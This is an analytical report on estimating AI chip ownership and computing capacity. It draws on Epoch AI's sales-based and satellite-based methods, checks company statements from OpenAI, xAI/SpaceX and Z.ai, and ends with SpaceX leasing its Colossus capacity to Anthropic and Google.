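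Once the totals are settled, Epoch AI attributes chips by a simple rule, crediting all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. The rule no longer works for Google, because Anthropic now has large TPU orders of its own. Broadcom has reported $21 billion of these orders, and its chief executive mentioned one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 TPUv7 chips. That would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the old rule would credit all of it to Google.

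### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its buyers

Nvidia's accounts list its largest direct customers without naming them, and these are usually manufacturers that assemble chips into servers, such as Foxconn, rather than the companies that will run the chips. But Nvidia also estimates where the chips end up. For most of 2025, it told investors that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes that group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that its five largest customers, those four and Meta, provided slightly over half.

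To divide that half among the companies, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's 19% of the total is about 21% of data-centre revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta, the next largest buyer among the American hyperscalers.

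Most of these estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI updates them using the companies' capital expenditure, the money they report spending on buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025, just as Meta was investing heavily in AI. There was little analyst coverage of Oracle, but it spent about half as much as Meta, so Epoch AI gave it 7–8%. Epoch AI kept Microsoft at 21% and put Amazon and Google at about 9% each.

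A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the shares themselves.

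Press reports help confirm that a company is a large buyer, but are less reliable on quantities. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. Epoch AI points out that servers with these chips typically cost under $50,000 per chip, or about $20 billion in total. The $40 billion may also cover an expansion of the site or other equipment.

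Epoch AI needs fewer assumptions for CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud", a newer type of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. When CoreWeave prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, and it has since published its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for installation. As a check, Epoch AI calculated how much rent the installed chips should have earned in 2025 and got $4.93 billion, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

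### The named owners and the remainder

The whole method rests on an accounting identity:

Chips sold = chips of the named owners + "Other"

Epoch AI estimates the left-hand side and the named owners separately, so "Other" is whatever remains. The table uses Epoch AI's rounded figures for the end of 2025, with a world total of about 20 million H100e, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

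| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Other | 3.3 | 17% |

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024, so ownership became more concentrated as the industry grew. Google held about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), so Google's position as the largest owner depends heavily on estimates of Broadcom's margins and chip mix.

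The "Other" category contains scientific laboratories, dozens of neoclouds and companies that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. It also contains many of the projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". Governments outside the United States promote these projects, but companies own most of them. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its data-centre revenue to sovereign AI in 2025.

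Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. "Other" was nearly three times as large, but a developer of Anthropic's size probably isn't hidden in it as a single owner. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, so the individual fleets in "Other" are presumably much smaller than Anthropic's. A developer would have to rent from many of them at once, and someone would probably disclose it. One large training run, however, requires far fewer chips. About 100,000 H100e at peak speed could match the computation behind Grok 4 in a month. That is only 3% of "Other", so the sales figures can't rule out a project of that size.

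Errors in the estimates for everyone else also affect "Other". Nvidia chips make up well over half of the world total, so an error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of them would change "Other" by more than half a million H100e, about as much as xAI owned. Sudden growth in "Other" could therefore mean that new buyers had appeared, or that an analyst had underestimated how many chips Meta owned.

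The ownership shares run only to the end of 2025, and the industry has grown quickly since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Broadcom had doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments from one fiscal quarter to the next. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also announced a dataset on chip imports, in which 72% of the compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The 10% isn't directly comparable with the 5% in the table, because the import data are based on the country where chips arrive, while the 5% covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, wherever they put them.

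### Who counts as an owner

Epoch AI defines ownership informally, as control over the chips, and advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. Legal ownership can be much more complicated, because large AI projects often place their hardware in a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets and borrow against them. The technology company then leases the hardware from it. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre has a joint owner, but Epoch AI assigns the chips to the technology company in such cases. This seems the right choice for finding AI developers, since an investor in Colossus 2 doesn't decide which models are trained there. If nobody outside knows which company is behind a vehicle, its chips would presumably end up in "Other".

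Chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. Some chips are rented out more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so even identifying the owner's direct customer may not reveal who uses the chips.

Epoch AI's dataset doesn't name individual Chinese owners. It puts all mainland Chinese buyers in one category and assigns every Huawei chip to it. The category covers private companies, not the Chinese state's holdings. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as smuggled ones, most of which are probably in "Other". Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger shows what Huawei can do at one site, but nobody has published a comparable breakdown of the Chinese total by company. The dataset therefore can't show whether a particular Chinese developer is compute-rich, only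 that Chinese companies together owned fewer chips than any one of the largest American hyperscalers.

Company accounts can occasionally help identify a buyer. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon disclosed that a single customer provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Many people suspected ByteDance, and separate reporting put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 main AI chips that Cambricon shipped that year, or 80%. The close match between the two figures makes the identification convincing. But 20,000 of these chips equal only about 5,000 H100e, far too few to make ByteDance compute-rich.

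Everyone who uses this method also depends on analysts such as Omdia and SemiAnalysis, who sell their full work privately. Epoch AI can use only what they make public, and usually can't see how they got their numbers. For example, it says it is unsure how reliable Omdia's breakdown of sales by Nvidia's rival AMD is, but uses it for lack of anything better. Other analysts' figures give some support to the estimates of how many chips exist, though not of who has them. Epoch AI works out how many components the estimated chip sales would have required, and the annual results are in line with those of JP Morgan, TrendForce and others.

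The published intervals for two companies can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more chips. This is because much of the uncertainty about one hyperscaler's Nvidia chips comes from not knowing how many chips Nvidia sold in total, which affects all the hyperscalers equally.

### Chips sold but not running

Chipmakers record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customers, which may be server manufacturers. The servers then have to reach a data centre with enough power, and technicians have to install them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that this takes three months. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, and the 4 million that weren't exceed the total in the "Other" category.

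The technology writer Ed Zitron thinks the delay is far longer. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies that take years to install the chips. His best evidence is a count from a source familiar with Microsoft's capacity, which he and The Guardian published in August 2026. The count was about 2.2 million chips, mostly H100s and H200s.

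The total doesn't support a delay of years. Epoch AI's shares imply that Microsoft had bought about 1.5 million Hoppers and Blackwells by October 2025 (21% of 6.84 million, plus a few per cent for the discount). If that is roughly right, Microsoft had more chips running in the summer of 2026 than it had bought by the previous autumn. The mix of chips fits Epoch AI's estimates less well, because Blackwells had by then made up most of Nvidia's sales for about a year, and a company that installed its purchases promptly should have had more of them. Zitron couldn't establish whether the count included chips set aside for OpenAI, which might explain the shortage of Blackwells. CoreWeave's disclosures point to a delay of one to three months, but CoreWeave has strong reasons to hurry, since chips in storage earn it nothing, so three months may be somewhat optimistic for a hyperscaler.

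Old chips cause an error in the same direction. Epoch AI adds up sales since 2022 and doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, though it thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years. So far the error is small, because early sales were much smaller than recent ones. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, compared with $111 billion in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year. The error will grow as the many Hopper chips bought in 2023 and 2024 age.

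### Checking sales against satellite images

The satellite estimates are most simply used as a minimum, since a company must own at least as many chips as it has in its known data centres. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene held about 250,000 H100e in September 2025. Its estimate of Oracle's share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 Nvidia H100e in the first three quarters of that year. About half of those purchases would then have gone to Abilene, Oracle's largest project, which is plausible. If the images had shown 600,000 H100e at Abilene, at least one of the estimates would have been wrong.

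CoreWeave's accounts provide a check on the conversion from power to chips used in the satellite estimates. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips, almost all of them Hoppers, and 290 MW of capacity, which Epoch AI takes to be IT power. That is 1,472 watts per chip, about 1% more than the 1,454 watts given by the formula in Epoch AI's data-centre methodology. This is one of the best confirmations of any step in either method, but it covers only Hoppers.

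Another comparison with CoreWeave is less convincing, because the close match seems to be partly luck. Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's 850 MW by Abilene's March 2026 ratio of computing capacity to power, 864 H100e per megawatt. The result was 734,000 H100e, close to its main estimate of 781,000 for CoreWeave's installed chips. But about half of CoreWeave's chips were Hoppers, which provide only about 680 H100e per megawatt, while Abilene uses the more efficient Blackwells. With Epoch AI's current ratio for Abilene, 1,240 H100e per megawatt, the same calculation would give 1.05 million H100e.

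Extrapolating from buildings to a company's whole fleet of chips can go wrong, as it did for Amazon. Before Amazon published its total, Epoch AI had estimated that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at the sites in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for Anthropic. To get from there to a total, it guessed what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Its first published estimate was 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. The estimate for the two sites may well have been right, since it was below Amazon's total. Most of the error probably came from the guesses about the chips elsewhere.

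No such comparison is possible for xAI, because its total of 550,000 H100e comes from the site estimates for Colossus 1 and 2. The two datasets would agree even if both were wrong. The chip types that Epoch AI infers from purchase records have a similar weakness. If it overestimates how many Blackwells Microsoft bought, it may also overestimate how many are in Microsoft's data centres, and the two estimates would seem to confirm each other. The estimate that the data-centre database covers 46% of the world's compute also depends on the sales estimates. If those are too high, the true share is higher and fewer chips are missing from the database.

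## How far company statements about computing power can be trusted

Analysts who work from satellite images or sales figures still rely on what companies tell them. They have confirmed or corrected their estimates using companies' own figures, such as Amazon's total for Trainium2 chips, Nvidia's count of Hopper chips and CoreWeave's power capacity. Other company statements have been badly wrong, or have described buildings that had no chips in them yet. To judge a statement, analysts can first ask what the company stands to lose if it is false.

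### What a false statement can cost

| Kind of statement | What the company risks | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors and penalties from regulators | Vague wording |
| Permit application | Refusal, fines and, for deliberate lies, prosecution | Describes plans |
| Technical paper | Its reputation among researchers | Leaves out whatever the company wants to keep secret |
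| Press release | Little, if it concerns plans | Mixes plans with finished work |
| Executive's post | Usually little | Undefined units |

This order is a rule of thumb and fits the United States best. A publicly traded company can also be sued over a press release or a post, but American law protects many forecasts, and several leading AI developers have been private companies for most of their history.

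On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk posted that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational, that it was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and that it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Teslarati, a trade publication, repeated the claim as fact and added that the site already exceeded San Francisco's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power four days before the post. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI estimated the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

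The claim fails even if it is read generously to cover both Colossus sites. The chips at Colossus 1 need about 353 MW of IT power, so the two sites together had roughly 590 MW, or 830 MW with cooling and other overheads at a peak PUE of 1.4. The April upgrade also didn't arrive on time. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW with overheads.

SpaceX's prospectus was much more accurate. It described an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300 chips and over 400 MW of "compute power", and Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* found enough cooling and generating equipment on the site in June to support it. Musk's posts still have some use, and Epoch AI has relied on them to date the start of earlier phases. They seem to be better evidence that something has been switched on than of its size.

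The law punishes companies for false filings much more than for vague ones. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for such disclosures, but Nvidia's wording doesn't make clear whether the AI company passed it.

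Permit applications bind a company more than announcements do, because a permit covers only the equipment listed in it. But applications usually give a maximum for some future date, and a company can install more than it is allowed to, as xAI did with its unpermitted turbines at Colossus.

Technical papers give regulators the most relevant information, since they can describe a particular training run. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Later in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Anyone who had assumed that this run used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips it used by a factor of about three.

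Court testimony would rank among the most reliable company statements about computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A witness under oath has a strong reason to describe plans honestly, but actual spending may still differ from the plan.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of chips

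OpenAI has published the most useful statement about a developer's total computing power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the company's capacity as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She used the figures to argue that revenue grows in line with compute, but she didn't define "GW" or name the chips.

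Epoch AI had to make assumptions about what OpenAI's power figures measure and how accurate they are. It assigns a 90% chance that they refer to IT power and a 10% chance that they refer to whole facilities, in which case it divides them by a PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) between 1.1 and 1.7. One of its reasons for preferring IT power is that treating the figures as facility power gives a "surprisingly low" total of just over a million H100 equivalents for 2025. This is a weak reason, because it means judging the evidence by whether the answer looks right, but the technology industry does usually quote IT power. Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 MW either way and for further error in OpenAI's own count. It estimates 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

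The next step is to guess the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's added power went to the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. The estimate depends a good deal on this mix. If all 1.9 GW had gone to Hoppers, at 1,453 watts each, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e. If it had all gone to B200s, at 2,090 watts each, OpenAI would have had 2.3 million. Epoch AI's mixture gives 1.74 million, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

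OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing provides a second estimate:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity based on spending and on power nearly agree for the end of 2025, at about 1.64 million H100 equivalents (H100e). They differ more for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the spending method has to convert a year's total into a rate at the year's end. The agreement for 2025 makes it unlikely that OpenAI exaggerated its capacity by much, although the interval for the spending estimate is wide (1.14 to 2.41 million).

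Rounding matters more for the early years. A reported "0.2 GW" could mean 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so OpenAI's power capacity may have grown between 7.6-fold and 12.7-fold in two years. Friar's claim that compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue 10-fold is therefore less exact than it looks. Power also understates the growth in computing speed, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI estimates that speed grew roughly 17-fold.

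OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI. The main figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI uses this figure with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. If anything, the spending evidence suggests the figure is too high, although OpenAI might be expected to understate a competitor's capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. It may have paid less for its chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, either of which could explain the gap between its spending and its reported capacity.

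### Units that don't match

Companies often give power in gigawatts without saying which equipment the figure includes. The table, calculated with Epoch AI's constants, shows how much this matters for B200 chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers.

| What "1 GW" covers | Watts per chip | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| Complete AI servers | 1,833 | 1.4 |
| All IT equipment | 2,090 | 1.2 |
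| Whole facility, at a PUE of 1.4 | 2,926 | 0.86 |

Listed companies can also be unclear about whether a power figure covers only computing equipment or includes overheads such as cooling. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX gave its "nameplate compute capacity" on 31 March as 1.0 GW. The chips that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 1 and 2 at about that time would need about 830 MW of IT power, so SpaceX's figure may include some overheads. World totals have the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, but this is the chips' rated power of 12 GW multiplied by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building.

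National totals are harder still to compare. Chinese officials publish theirs in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second), but the totals don't all use the same number format, and a chip can do many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and about 30 times as fast as with ordinary 32-bit ones. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, would be about 2,200 EFLOPS in the 8-bit format, 1,100 in the 16-bit format and only 74 in the 32-bit one.

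A reader who compares a 16-bit total from one year with a 32-bit total from another could see a fifteenfold change in computing power when there was none. Even when the number format is known, a national total can include ordinary servers, and it doesn't show which companies have the AI chips.

### Converting money into power

Companies report capital spending more often than power. Of the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that Epoch AI assumes, $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Dividing by the total gives a rough estimate of power:

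IT power in GW = capital spending in billions of dollars ÷ 38

Oracle was reported to be spending $40 billion on chips for Abilene. For that sum, this calculation gives 1.05 GW, 28% more than Epoch AI's current estimate of 824 MW for the site. But since the money was reportedly for chips, the right divisor is $26 billion per GW, which gives 1.54 GW, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate.

Estimates based on spending can also be too low. xAI's capital spending on Colossus in 2024 was about $6 billion, which converts to 158 MW. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 167,000 Hopper chips were running there at the end of the year, which would need 243 MW. At 243 MW, the spending comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's figure for servers and networking alone, so either the spending figure left out much of the cost of the building or xAI built unusually cheaply.

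With errors like these, an analyst should allow for a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI warns that costs depend on the hardware, the discount, local wages and tax breaks, and that an owner may pay some of them years after a site opens. An analyst can't test the conversion against Epoch AI's cost figures for individual sites, because Epoch AI calculates those figures from power with the same formula.

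An analyst who misunderstands what a price covers can make a much larger mistake. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes an early draft of the prospectus that put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar calculated that, at that cost, SpaceX could recover its investment from a single customer's payments in under a month. Epoch AI puts the full cost at $38 million per megawatt, 14 times as much. The draft figure is about a quarter of what Epoch AI allows for construction, so it probably leaves out the chips. At the full cost, the same payments would take more than a year to cover the two clusters.

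Government spending plans are also hard to convert into computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026), Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on AI data centres, with at least 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers. At Epoch AI's figure for cost per gigawatt, that would buy 7.8 GW of IT power. If the data centres matched the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, this could mean about 3.7 million H100e. With B200s, it could mean more than nine million. Neither number is a forecast, because Chinese prices differ and the chips may not be made in time.

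### Announced, contracted, built and operating

Many misleading statements about capacity are true, but of an earlier stage of a project than readers assume. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that the Abilene site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but The Information pointed out that the grid operator could supply power for only eight. An observer who counted all 20 would have credited Oracle with two and a half times as many buildings as the grid could power.

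A contract is firmer evidence, but the capacity may arrive much later. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing power up to the end of 2031, or roughly $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion, and only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of it. Those two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most about $200 million that quarter, several months after the deal was announced. That is equivalent to $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's yearly average.

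"Built" can describe anything from a steel frame to a hall full of servers. When Crusoe, the company building the Abilene data centre, announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building, it meant that the structural frame was up. The chips and cooling still had to be installed. In March 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of a projected 1.2 GW.

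Plans can also specify chips that the builder doesn't have. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* cites two senior Biden administration officials who thought there were closer to 25,000 such chips in China. Some of the data centres were under construction despite the apparent shortage.

### The report about Z.ai's data centre

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. According to Tom's Hardware, the report relied on one unnamed person, who didn't give the location, cost or construction dates. The person also said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

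Chip supply provides a rough test. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply about 665 Huawei chips per megawatt of IT power. At that density, a gigawatt would require 665,000 chips, about 82% of the 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in all of 2025. If the gigawatt covers the entire facility, the number falls to about 475,000, or 58%. Huawei has other customers and large data centres of its own, so Z.ai is very unlikely to have filled the site by July.

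Five clusters of 10,000 chips would use about 75 MW, less than a tenth of the advertised capacity. "Several" and "more than" allow for a larger total, but the report is consistent with a building designed for a gigawatt that contained only a small fraction of the chips it was designed to hold.

Z.ai probably has enough chips to train large models, given this evidence and its release in June of GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model. But the report is poor evidence that its computing power matches that of an American site with the same electrical capacity.

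### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to stay silent

Investors reward large claims. According to Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026), Z.ai's shares rose 37% the day after Bloomberg's report, having fallen more than 40% in a week. The company didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Two months later it announced plans to raise about $5 billion from investors, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) reported. This doesn't show that Z.ai was behind Bloomberg's report, but the company had little reason to correct any exaggeration in it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* presents Friar's figures for OpenAI as also aimed at investors, and links them to preparations for a share listing.

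Export controls discourage companies from disclosing which chips they use. The United States put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, which cut off its legal access to Nvidia's chips. A company in that position has a reason not to discuss any restricted chips it might have, and naming a Chinese supplier could draw attention to that supplier. Competition also discourages disclosure. Developers and cloud companies often keep secret who uses a particular data centre, and publishing a training budget would help competitors work out how a model was made.

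Sometimes a company's actions reveal a shortage of compute. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, saying it wanted to keep its compute for existing ones. Turning away paying customers loses revenue, so the decision is more convincing than most statements about capacity, though it doesn't show outsiders how much compute Moonshot has.

### Whether developers now disclose more or less

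Companies have become less open about how much compute they use for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training compute was among the least disclosed topics. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. xAI, included for the first time, scored 14.

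Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies that disclose little. The average was 37 in 2023. It was unusually high in 2024 because the researchers had asked companies for reports, and several gave their training FLOP for the first time.

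In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the compute used to train its model (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and the energy consumed. In 2025 it disclosed neither, but Wan and colleagues nevertheless ranked it among the three most transparent companies. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025.

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, August 2026) names ten of OpenAI's suppliers and partners but doesn't update the figure for total capacity that Friar gave in January. SpaceX, by contrast, began publishing capacity figures when it sold shares to the public. Other developers that list their shares will probably have to disclose more about their spending and contracts, but they can do so without revealing how many FLOP they used to train any model.

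## Chips owned by one company and used by another

When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, it had to tell investors who was paying to use its AI chips, and some of the largest customers were its competitors. Until then, xAI's two Colossus data centres had been one of the easiest cases for identifying an AI developer from its hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major company working purely on AI that owned most of the compute it used. An observer who looked up the owner of the buildings and assumed that the owner's models ran inside would have been right.

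### Colossus before and after the leases

At the end of 2025, this observer would have correctly identified xAI from chip ownership and credited it with about 550,000 H100e, close to the roughly 615,000 that Epoch AI later estimated it was using. xAI reportedly had some smaller sites elsewhere, which could explain the difference.

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It didn't mention a price, but SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, published one two weeks later in its prospectus. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity across both Colossus sites, while SpaceX trained its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total.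 By June the prospectus also gave the number of chips, about 325,000.

SpaceX then signed two more tenants. Google agreed on 5 June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026, according to SpaceX's description of the contract, quoted in Robonomics' newsletter post *SpaceX*. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July.

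Satellite images would have shown none of this. A chip running Anthropic's models gives off as much heat as one running Grok, so even thermal images would look the same. The observer would have found SpaceX's name on the permits and, by late 2026, credited it with 1.4 million H100e, with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 and about 300,000 at Colossus 1. With two and a half times as much compute as at the end of 2025, SpaceX would have looked like a company quickly becoming a leader in training its own models.

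SpaceX had rented out more than half of the computing capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Robonomics assumes that Colossus 1 holds about 230,000 chips and that Anthropic rents them all, which puts Anthropic's other 95,000 chips at Colossus 2. Google rents another 110,000 there, for a total of 205,000. Robonomics calculates that this is around 40% of the site, based on a total of 550,000 chips, but that total looks like the planned size. Epoch AI's current estimate for the site corresponds to about 440,000 chips at 2.5 H100e each, which raises the rented share to 47%. Across both sites, tenants would have about 820,000 of the 1.4 million H100e.

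Even that was soon out of date, because Anthropic amended its agreements with SpaceX. It disclosed in October that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. If the extra $1.85 billion a month buys chips at the price Google pays, about $8,400 per chip per month, Anthropic is getting roughly 220,000 more chips. Tenants would then be using almost all the chips that Epoch AI counts at the two sites. SpaceX presumably keeps some chips for Grok, so either Anthropic is paying more per chip than Google or some of the capacity is in halls that Epoch AI hasn't counted yet. The second explanation is plausible. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital spending of $19.6 billion in the third quarter alone, although some of that went on rockets and satellites.

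SpaceX's later accounts are less informative than its prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, points out that SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since June. SpaceX reports only that "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. The amount fits, because it equals $1.68 billion a month, which is between the rate agreed in June and the full rate agreed in October. Gerut puts the revenue of SpaceX's AI division at $7.56 billion for the quarter. If all of Customer B's payments were for computing, about two thirds of that revenue came from one competing developer.

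The tenants could also leave quickly. Elon Musk described the original deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. When the US securities regulator asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed the agreements as important contracts, SpaceX replied that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Under the October terms, as Cape Fear Advisors reads them, either company can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could leave part of Colossus by April. Observers have to keep checking who uses a data centre, because the user can change in a few months without any construction.

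### A developer that owns almost nothing

An observer would learn little about Anthropic's compute by looking for property the company owns. Its accounts became public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), by the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 13 MW, or 15,000 H100e. Over the same six months, Anthropic's expenses for compute and infrastructure were $8.9 billion, 18 times as much, and most of its compute was in other companies' data centres.

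The future commitments are far larger. By 30 June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic had also committed to at least $265.6 billion of other purchases. After June it added or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more.

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's planned spending on compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542–567 billion. A week later Anthropic amended its filing, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gave a headline figure of $895.4 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the measures in the original filing overlap and cover different kinds of obligation, so readers can't add them up. None of these totals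 shows how many chips Anthropic is using now, since most of the money is for capacity it will receive later.

Anthropic is also starting to arrange some of its data centres itself, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips, and other companies build and run the facilities that house them. Anthropic names Fluidstack as one of these companies. The first facility opened in 2026. An observer who traced one of these sites might find a landlord, a developer, an operator and a chip-leasing company before reaching Anthropic.

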